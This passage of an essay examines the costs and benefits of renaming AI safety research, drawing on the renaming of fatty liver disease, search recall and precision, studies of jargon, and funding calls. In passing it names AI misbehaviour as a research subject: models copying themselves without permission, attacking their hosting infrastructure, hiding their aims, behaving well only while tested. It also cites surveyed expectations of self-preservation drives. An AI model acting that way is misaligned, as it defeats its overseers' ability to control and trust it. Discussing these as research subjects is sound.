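Pinker's theory predicts that the new name will eventually sound as bad as the old one. That may still happen, but the new name has already been useful if it led doctors to speak openly to patients who would otherwise not have known their diagnosis.

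### Fatty liver disease

Specialists objected to the name "nonalcoholic fatty liver disease", or NAFLD, because it defined the disease by what it was not and because many people found it insulting. Three international liver associations chose a replacement through a Delphi process, in which experts vote on draft statements over several rounds. *From Nonalcoholic Fatty Liver Disease to Metabolic Dysfunction-Associated Steatotic Liver Disease* reports that 74% of participants wanted a new name and 61% thought "nonalcoholic" was stigmatizing. In June 2023 the associations announced "metabolic dysfunction-associated steatotic liver disease", or MASLD. "Steatotic" also means fatty, but fewer patients will recognise the word.

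They changed the diagnostic criteria at the same time. According to *MetALD*, doctors had diagnosed NAFLD when at least 5% of liver cells contained excess fat and they could find no other cause, such as drinking 30 grams of alcohol a day or more for a man. For MASLD, a patient must also have at least one risk factor such as diabetes. A new category, MetALD, covers people who have metabolic problems and also drink more. The effect of the change depends on the patient:

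| Patient with a fatty liver | Diagnosis before | Diagnosis now |
|---|---|---|
| Drinks little and has diabetes | NAFLD | MASLD |
| Drinks little and has no metabolic risk factor or other known cause | NAFLD | Fatty liver of unknown cause |
| A man who drinks 40 grams of alcohol a day and has diabetes | Not NAFLD | MetALD |

Only the name changed for the first patient, while the other two moved to different categories. If researchers later find that MASLD patients fare differently from NAFLD patients, the new criteria may be responsible, because the two groups do not contain exactly the same people. According to the 2026 review *The NLRP3 inflammasome in metabolic dysfunction-associated steatotic liver disease*, the vast majority of former NAFLD patients meet the new criteria, so the difference should usually be small. In Sartori's terms, the intension changed a good deal, but the extension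 hardly changed.

The new diagnosis improves on the old one by naming a likely cause. The panel's votes can't show whether it reduces stigma, because they record what experts thought of the old words rather than how patients felt under the new ones.

Uptake was fastest where one organisation controlled the wording. *Intelligent Liver Function Testing (iLFT)* describes an automated testing service that put the new names into its reports in 2024 and sent its users a newsletter explaining them. Individual doctors found the change harder. In *Embracing the principles of practice transfer to get the word out*, Carr (2023) contrasted worldwide endorsement of the name with its actual adoption. She had helped to choose the name but called her own efforts to promote it "rather haphazard". The old terms remain even in the 2026 review, because most of the literature still used them.

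An expert panel had already proposed a replacement in 2020, "metabolic-associated fatty liver disease" (MAFLD), which kept the word "fatty" and lasted only three years before the associations chose another name. *The importance of patient engagement in the multimodal treatment of MASLD* says that having three acronyms for essentially one disease confused the scientific literature and left patients with inconsistent information. The name kept changing without being captured, because the specialists were trying to improve it and did not agree on the first attempt.

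### What carries over to AI

Japan renamed schizophrenia because the old name carried stigma, not because people had stretched it to cover unrelated illnesses. The case therefore provides little evidence about whether a new name for catastrophic-risk work would keep its meaning. It is more relevant to people who avoid the word "safety" because it has begun to sound bad. If officials will discuss loss of control as a "security" issue but not as a "safety" issue, a new name could help as it helped Japanese doctors, even if it is no more precise.

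The liver specialists did want a more informative name, so their case is closer to that of existential safety. But the diagnostic criteria determine who has MASLD more than the name does, and they would work the same way under the old name, "NAFLD". A research field has no such test for membership, and no equivalent of the liver associations to put a name into guidelines. The old liver terms were still in use three years later, so a name that AI researchers propose in a paper or blog post will probably catch on even more slowly.

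### An experiment that would test field names

No published experiment seems to have tested whether a new name for the field helps readers tell catastrophic-risk work from product safety, though such an experiment would not be hard to run.

Researchers could write short summaries of 24 real projects without naming any field. Eight would concern only catastrophic risk, such as a test of whether a model can copy itself without permission. Eight would concern only product safety, such as reducing how often a chatbot invents drug doses. The last eight would be mixed, such as training a model to refuse to help with either insults or pathogens. Specialists from both areas would sort the summaries beforehand, and any summary they disagreed about would count as mixed.

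Each participant would then read that a fund supports work on one of "AI safety", "AI alignment", "AI security", "existential safety" or "preventing AI takeover", and would pick the projects the fund probably supports. Each person should see only one name, to avoid the comparisons that affected the British pilot. GovAI's *Appendix C* describes a similar, earlier survey experiment on what the American public considers to be AI, automation, machine learning and robotics.

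The main score would be the share of catastrophic-risk projects that a person picks minus the share of product projects. If readers of "AI safety" pick an average of seven of the eight catastrophic-risk projects and six of the eight product projects, their score is 87.5% − 75%, or 12.5 points. If readers of "existential safety" pick six and two, their score is 75% − 25%, or 50 points, even though they picked fewer catastrophic-risk projects. The mixed projects would not count towards the score, but they would show whether a name leads people to exclude work that serves both purposes.

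Half of the participants should also get a one-sentence definition with the name. Langer and colleagues expect names to matter less when people know more about the thing named. If "AI safety" with a definition scored as well as "existential safety", the field could keep its name and define it, much as Jha and colleagues recommend. If the gap remained, the case for a new name would be stronger.

Another variation could test the treadmill view. Before choosing projects, some participants would read five company announcements that use their assigned name for ordinary product work, and the others would read announcements that don't use it. If the scores for every name fell by about the same amount, that would suggest that no name's wording protects it from losing its meaning. If the score for "existential safety" barely fell because readers thought the companies were misusing the name, that would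 be evidence against the treadmill view.

Testing five names, with or without a definition and with two kinds of announcement, would take 20 groups. If individual scores have a standard deviation of 25 points and the researchers want to detect a 10-point difference between two groups, a common rule of thumb gives 16 × (25/10)² = 100 people per group, or 2,000 in all. Rethink Priorities recruited about that many for its American study of names.

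The public would be easiest to recruit, but grantmakers, legislators' staff and AI researchers matter more because they act on these names. Experimenters should not assume that experts know the terms, since Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 AI experts and found many unfamiliar with specific AI safety concepts. Participants could also divide real money among the projects, which would show whether the name affects their decisions as well as their classifications.

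A single experiment would measure only how people understand the names now. Repeating it every year with the same summaries and new participants would show whether, and how quickly, each name loses its meaning.

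## What changing terms costs newcomers, funders and literature searches

Even a name that did well in such an experiment would create extra work. Anyone looking for earlier research has to search for both the old and new names, newcomers have to learn both, and funders have to decide which to use in a call for proposals. With term churn, the repeated replacement of names for much the same subject, people have to do this work again after each change. But keeping an ambiguous name also causes problems for the people who use it.

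### Two names for a hundred papers

Librarians judge a search by its recall (the share of all relevant papers it finds) and its precision (the share of its results that are relevant).

Suppose that 100 papers deal with preventing the loss of control of AI. Some use the field's old name, which product teams also use, and some use a newer, narrower one. A search for the old name returns 600 papers, of which 60 are relevant. A search for the new name returns 30, of which 25 are relevant. Ten relevant papers use both names, and no irrelevant paper does. Searching for both names finds 60 + 25 − 10 = 75 relevant papers among 600 + 30 − 10 = 620 results.

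| Search | Results | Relevant papers found | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old name | 600 | 60 | 60% | 10% |
| New name | 30 | 25 | 25% | 83% |
| Both names | 620 | 75 | 75% | 12% |

A student who needs something to read by tomorrow should search for the new name, since five out of six results will be useful. Someone writing a thorough review must search for both names, and reading the results at a minute per abstract will take more than ten hours. The remaining 25 papers use neither name, so the reviewer will find them only by other means, such as following references.

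A person who knows only the old name misses 15 papers because their authors changed terms. The same person also gets 540 irrelevant results, about nine hours of reading, because the old name is so broad. The irrelevant results take more time, but the missing papers are harder to notice because they don't appear in the search.

A real search gave similar figures. For *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (2025), McKinlay, De Vos and colleagues searched Scopus, a large database of academic papers, for work on value alignment and human preferences. After screening, they kept 128 of the 734 results (17%). They found another 44 relevant papers by following the references in those 128, so the search had found 74% of the 172 papers they had by then. The true share may have been lower, because both methods may have missed other papers. Differences in terminology can't explain all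 44 omissions, since the search covered only computer science. They had added that limit partly because "value alignment" kept matching unrelated papers in engineering and mathematics.

### How often people choose the same word

People rarely choose the same name for something without some contact. *The vocabulary problem in human-system communication* (Furnas, Landauer and colleagues, 1987) studied the words people spontaneously chose for things in five areas of computer use. *Lexical Entrainment in Spontaneous Dialog* (Brennan, 1996) reports that two people had only a 7% to 18% chance of giving a command the same name. For example, people who want to get rid of a file might try "remove", "erase", "kill" or "trash".

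Accepting more words helps less than one might expect. Even with 20 synonyms for a command, the chance that two people would choose the same term was only about 80%. Different commands also shared synonyms, so in an application with just 25 commands, two people who chose the same word meant the same command only 15% of the time. A field that accepts every proposed name would have a similar problem, because searching for each extra name would return more relevant papers but also more irrelevant ones.

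Researchers have an advantage over those computer users because they read and talk to one another. In Brennan's own experiments, pairs of people who could not see each other talked until they had arranged matching sets of picture cards in the same order. Different pairs chose the same term for an object only about 10% of the time, but each pair soon settled on a term and kept it. If the cards showed several fish, a pair might say "the rainbow fish". When a later set had only one fish, "fish" would have been enough, but people still used the exact longer term about half the time. They were more likely to drop the longer term with a new partner.

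Groups that talk mainly among themselves will each settle on their own vocabulary, without any bad faith. This may be part of why newcomers to language-model interpretability reinvented tools that specialists had already published under another name.

The experiments also suggest one reason qualifiers disappear. Pairs often shortened their terms, from "the rainbow fish with the curved back" to "the rainbow fish", and both still knew which card they meant. People who shorten "AGI existential safety" to "AI safety" may be doing the same. They can drop the qualifier because it has already established what they mean, but someone who joins later hears only the short form.

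### The middle of a change

In *Measuring the Extent of the Synonym Problem in Full-Text Searching*, Beall and Kafadar (2008) measured the share of pages people miss when they search for only one of two synonyms. In 2007 they searched Yahoo! for 90 pairs of single-word synonyms from a library's subject headings. On average, a search for the more common word found about 88% of the pages that used either word, while a search for the rarer word usually found 20% or less. Searching for "diaconate" missed 95% of the pages, while searching for "deacons" missed 9%. Searches for "preparedness" and "readiness" each found about half.

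If field names work the same way, searches miss the most papers partway through a change of name. At first few authors use the new name, so a search for the old one misses little. Once the papers are split about evenly between the two names, a search for either misses about half. Later, a search for the new name finds nearly everything except the older work. A field that changes its name every few years may never reach that stage. If its papers are divided evenly among four names, a search for one of them finds a quarter.

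The benefits of a precise name also come late. In the invented example, the new name saves the thorough reviewer no time, because 50 of the relevant papers appear only under the old name, and finding them means going through its 600 results. The new name starts to save time only when most of the papers worth finding use it. Frequent renaming therefore brings most of the drawbacks and few of the benefits.

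Beall and Kafadar studied exact synonyms on web pages, whereas "AI safety" and "existential safety" differ in meaning. Search tools have also improved since 2007. An AI assistant that knows the field's history can search for every name at once, so changing terms should bother casual readers much less. But systematic reviewers still have to publish their exact search terms so others can repeat the search.

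Different groups of biologists discovered the proteins now called the CCN family and gave the same proteins different acronyms, one of which was NOV. *The case of Connective Tissue Growth Factor (CTGF)* reports that a search for NOV in PubMed, a database of medical papers, returns 3,668,093 results because it also matches "novel" and "November". Members of a scientific society's steering committee proposed consistent names, but several groups kept using the old ones for years, and a few organised opposition to one of the changes. This account comes from a supporter of the new names, who may be a little hard on the opponents. Still, an organised effort to replace a plainly bad name did not bring quick change.

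By contrast, a search for "AI notkilleveryoneism" would miss almost all the research, though nearly everything it found would be relevant.

### What newcomers know

Field's survey shows how many AI experts were unfamiliar with particular terms. These are the shares who had never heard of a term or had only heard of it:

| Term | Meaning | Unfamiliar |
|---|---|---|
| AI alignment problem | Making AI reliably pursue human values and interests | 33% |
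| Scalable oversight | Supervising AI systems as they become more capable than people | 58% |
| Instrumental convergence | The tendency of agents with different goals to seek the same things, such as survival | 63% |
| Coherent extrapolated volition | What humanity would want if it were wiser and better informed | 77% |
| Logistic regression | A standard statistical method | 2% |
| Empirical risk minimization | Choosing the model that makes the smallest errors on its training data | 43% |

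The paper's abstract says only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence, but in the results 21% is the share who knew it well or fairly well. For comparison, the last row shows that many experts also don't know specialist terms from ordinary machine learning.

People can agree with an idea without knowing its name. Most of the experts were unfamiliar with the term "instrumental convergence", but 51% agreed that drives for self-preservation would emerge in sufficiently advanced AI, which is close to what the concept predicts. A safety researcher who took unfamiliarity with the term for disagreement would often be wrong.

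Field also found that people who knew the vocabulary were more worried. Of those familiar with scalable oversight, 15% agreed that people can always turn off an AI that behaves badly, compared with 41% of the rest. Field suspects that some scepticism comes from unfamiliarity with the research. But people who already worry about AI have more reason to read about it, so the worry may have come first. Only about one in ten people Field emailed replied, and most of the safety researchers came from a single fellowship programme.

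*Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), an earlier survey of machine-learning researchers, found much greater familiarity with AI safety, which it described to them as making systems more robust, more trustworthy and better at doing what their operators intend. Only 3% said they were not familiar with it at all, and 15% said they were very familiar. The two surveys' figures don't conflict, because they asked about different things. A newcomer could truthfully claim to know "AI safety" in the broad sense without recognising most of the terms in Field's table.

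### Jargon and definitions

Shulman and colleagues (2020) found in *The Effects of Jargon on Processing Fluency, Self-Perceptions, and Scientific Engagement* that defining each term when it first appears does not fully solve the problem. In their study, 650 adults read paragraphs about self-driving cars, surgical robots and 3D bioprinting, according to Ohio State News' *The use of jargon kills people's interest in science, politics*. Jargon made the text harder to process even when it was defined. It also made readers identify less with the science community, which in turn affected how interested they said they were and how well they thought they understood.

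The participants were members of the public, and much of the evidence is self-reported, so the findings may not apply to a doctoral student who is new to alignment. Still, the results suggest that a funder's definition of "existential safety" could settle what the term means and still put off some readers.

Bullock, Colón Amill and colleagues (2019) found, also with 650 participants, that jargon made people resist persuasion more, see emerging technologies as riskier and support them less. The jargon had these effects because it made the text hard to process, so if a campaigner's jargon made the public worry more about AI, that would not mean readers had understood the campaigner's argument.

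Jargon can also give people a false sense of understanding. *Scientific jargon can be ‘satisfying’ — but misleading* (Rogers and Shulman, 2025) discusses nine experiments in which nearly 6,700 people read complete or circular explanations of scientific phenomena, written in plain language or in jargon. Jargon had different effects on how people perceived an explanation and how well they understood it. "The model resisted correction because it lacks corrigibility" is also circular, since corrigibility means willingness to accept correction, but a newcomer might still find it a satisfying explanation.

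Researchers may avoid unfamiliar words too. Daily Nous' *Jargon & Citation in Philosophy* (2021) reports a finding by Alejandro Martínez and Stefano Mammola that papers on caves received fewer citations when their titles and abstracts contained more jargon. They chose caves because anthropologists, ecologists, geologists and zoologists all study them and bring their own terms. AI safety similarly attracts philosophers, engineers and lawyers. But papers with more jargon may also cover narrower subjects, which would reduce their citations regardless of wording.

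A much larger study, *Words as Gatekeepers* (Lucy, Dodge and colleagues, 2023), found a less simple pattern in 12 million abstracts. It distinguished words peculiar to a discipline from familiar words with special meanings, such as "bias", which can mean a voltage in electronics, a preference in psychology or an error in climate research. In computer science, abstracts with more peculiar words received fewer citations, while those with more special meanings received more. Both kinds of jargon were associated with citations from a narrower range of disciplines in computer science, and at least one kind was in nearly every field.

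"Corrigibility" looks like a technical term, so readers know to look it up, but they may never notice that familiar words like "safety" and "alignment" have special meanings. The study doesn't show which kind of term is worse for newcomers, because it measured single words and citations, and its results are correlations.

### Most new terms disappear

A newcomer also has to guess which new terms are worth learning. Barnett and Doubleday (2020), in *The growth of acronyms in the scientific literature*, searched more than 24 million titles and 18 million abstracts of medical and health papers and found about 1.1 million different acronyms. 30% appeared only once, 49% appeared two to ten times, and 0.2% appeared more than 10,000 times. Only 11% were used by another paper in the same journal within a year of their first use, and reuse has become slower since the 1960s.

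Popular acronyms also cause confusion. In medicine, "UA" has 18 meanings, and "HR" can mean heart rate or hazard ratio (a statistical measure of risk).

An acronym usually just saves space in one paper, while someone who names a field wants others to adopt the name, so the two may survive at quite different rates. But if most proposed terms for catastrophic-risk work also disappear, students who learn each new one will waste much of their effort. They would do better to learn what problem the researchers want to solve and wait to see which name lasts.

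### A call for proposals is also a search

A funder who announces a grant programme is searching for people, and can judge the announcement by recall and precision too. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 60 teams could do good work on loss of control and that each application takes two hours to assess. The funder can advertise under a broad name, a narrow name, or a broad name with a paragraph on what work is eligible.

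| Call | Applications | Suitable | Recall | Precision | Hours of assessment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "AI safety" only | 200 | 50 | 83% | 25% | 400 |
| "Existential safety" only | 30 | 24 | 40% | 80% | 60 |
| "AI safety" with a scope paragraph | 90 | 48 | 80% | 53% | 180 |

The narrow name saves the most time but loses 36 suitable teams, perhaps because they do the same work under another name or think the fund is for philosophers. The scope paragraph loses 12 and takes less than half as long as the broad name alone. Results from real calls may be quite different. A funder could test this by sending one wording to half of its mailing list and another to the rest.

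*AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) is a research agenda that draws on more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and civil society. Under the name "AI security", it includes research on helping AI write more secure code, which any software company might want to sell. It also includes research on cases where an advanced AI attacks the infrastructure that hosts it, which is much closer to what people who fear an AI takeover study. A fund for "AI security" would have to accept both kinds of proposal, but a fund that copied one of the agenda's short descriptions could choose between them.

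Funders who borrow a list of priorities should also check who wrote it. Irregular, which sells security testing to AI developers and governments, employs some of the people who wrote the agenda, and the paper discloses that several recommendations could expand the market for the company's services. Independent reviewers read that disclosure and checked the recommendations for signs of bias. Nothing suggests that the company distorted the agenda, but a firm that helps define a field can gain from the definition even if everyone behaves properly.

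An explicit definition can still be too broad for a funder's purpose. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) notes that the literature defines alignment in incompatible ways. It says scientists don't know what coherent goals or values today's systems have, if any, so in practice much research uses the working definition "ensuring that AI behaves as intended". This definition is clear, but it also covers work to stop a chatbot inventing drug doses, so a funder who adopted it would receive many proposals about product safety.

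The UK's Alignment Project has the ambiguous word "alignment" in its name, so if it wants to exclude ordinary product work, it has to do so in its description of eligible research. For example, it could ask for methods that help people detect when a model is hiding its aims, and require applicants to name a result that would show their method had failed. Applicants could meet these requirements whatever they call their field, and they would gain little by renaming work that can't.

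Nobody seems to have counted how often applicants relabel old projects to fit a new funding call. The specialists who took up the name "mechanistic interpretability" when it attracted grants are still the best example. A funder could look for other cases by comparing proposals with the applicants' earlier papers. If the methods and measurements are the same and only the first paragraph has changed, the applicant has probably relabelled the work, though it may still be worth funding.

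### What it costs to keep an ambiguous name

Keeping an old term also has costs, which are easier to overlook because people are used to them. In the 2021 survey of machine-learning researchers, 68% thought the field should give AI safety a higher priority, compared with 47% in a similar survey in 2016. According to the survey paper, the increase may be due to the surveys' different definitions of AI safety, so readers can't tell whether researchers became more concerned.

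Ambiguity can also undermine methods borrowed from other fields. Khlaaf points out that techniques from hardware, cybersecurity and system safety engineering depend on distinguishing requirements from safety. A team that uses "safety" for both might follow every step of a technique and still fail to look for hazards in a system that works as intended. This team needs separate words for requirements and hazards, so renaming the field would not help it.

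Readers of the research also have to guess. McKinlay and colleagues complain that definitions of value alignment are often shallow and that some papers on it don't define it at all. Jha and colleagues quote one definition of alignment that refers to human values and another that refers to the goals and values that designers intend. An AI that helps its designers defraud the public would satisfy only the second. To address the confusion, McKinlay and colleagues define value alignment as an ongoing process between people and autonomous agents. This new definition may be better than the others, but it also gives newcomers another one to learn.

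An ambiguous name confuses people for as long as they use it, while most of the disruption from changing it happens during the transition. A replacement is therefore more worthwhile the longer it lasts.

### Keeping the old name findable

The easiest remedy is for authors who adopt a new name to list the old one in their keywords. In the search example, if the 15 papers that used only the new name had done this, a search for the old name alone would have found all 75 relevant papers, among 615 results. Pottier, Lagisz and colleagues (2024), in *Title, abstract and keywords*, similarly suggest using the most common terms in the title and abstract and saving synonyms for the keywords. They base this partly on evidence and partly on their experience of reviewing research in ecology. Authors usually have room for synonyms, since 92% of the 5,323 studies surveyed used keywords that merely repeated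 words from the title or abstract.

Pottier and colleagues also advise authors to write phrases out in full. A search for the exact phrase "AI alignment" will miss a paper that contains only "AI safety and alignment", but will find one that contains "AI safety and AI alignment". They warn against umbrella terms that go beyond the subject, such as "climate change" for a study of deforestation and amphibians. A paper on whether models can copy themselves can reasonably list "AI safety" as a keyword, but should not add "AI ethics" just to attract more readers.

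Adding the new name to old papers would help even more. If somebody attached it to the 50 relevant papers that appear only under the old name, a search for the new name would return 80 results, 75 of them relevant, for a recall of 75% and a precision of 94%. Somebody would have to read through the old name's 600 results once, which every reviewer has to do now. Libraries already keep controlled vocabularies, which list one preferred term for each subject and refer readers to it from the others. Beall and Kafadar recommend that search systems use these vocabularies. Patrick Durusau, who writes about indexing, quotes the 1987 study's finding that rich lists of aliases can make people's attempts three to five times as successful.

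Authors should not be the only ones who decide which papers get the narrow name, because product teams could add a respected keyword as easily as anyone else. An independent indexer would make that harder. The old name is already broad, so it doesn't need this protection.

Reviewers and editors can help by asking authors what they mean. In one of Brennan's experiments, people typed questions to a computer that sometimes used a different word from theirs. When it used its own word without comment, 37% adopted it at the next opportunity. When it first asked whether they meant that word, 94% did. The participants were students, who may have adopted the word because they feared the program would not understand them otherwise, and researchers are more likely to argue. But a reviewer who asks "By alignment, do you mean that the model follows instructions?" will probably get a clearer paper than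 one who silently uses a preferred term.

Introductions may help newcomers most when they start with words those readers already know. In a pilot study by Vael Gates and Collin Burns, 28 machine-learning researchers preferred introductions to AI safety written for people like them, which tended to be more technical and less philosophical. An introduction for that audience could describe a model that behaves well only while its developers are testing it, then give the field's name for the problem and any older names the reader will need for a search.

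Gekker and colleagues include harmonised terminology among their priorities for AI security, though participants did not rate it among the ten most important. Participants rated a shared hub for tools, guidance and teaching materials as the most cost-effective priority. Such a hub could also keep a dated list of the field's names, with a sentence on what each meant at the time.
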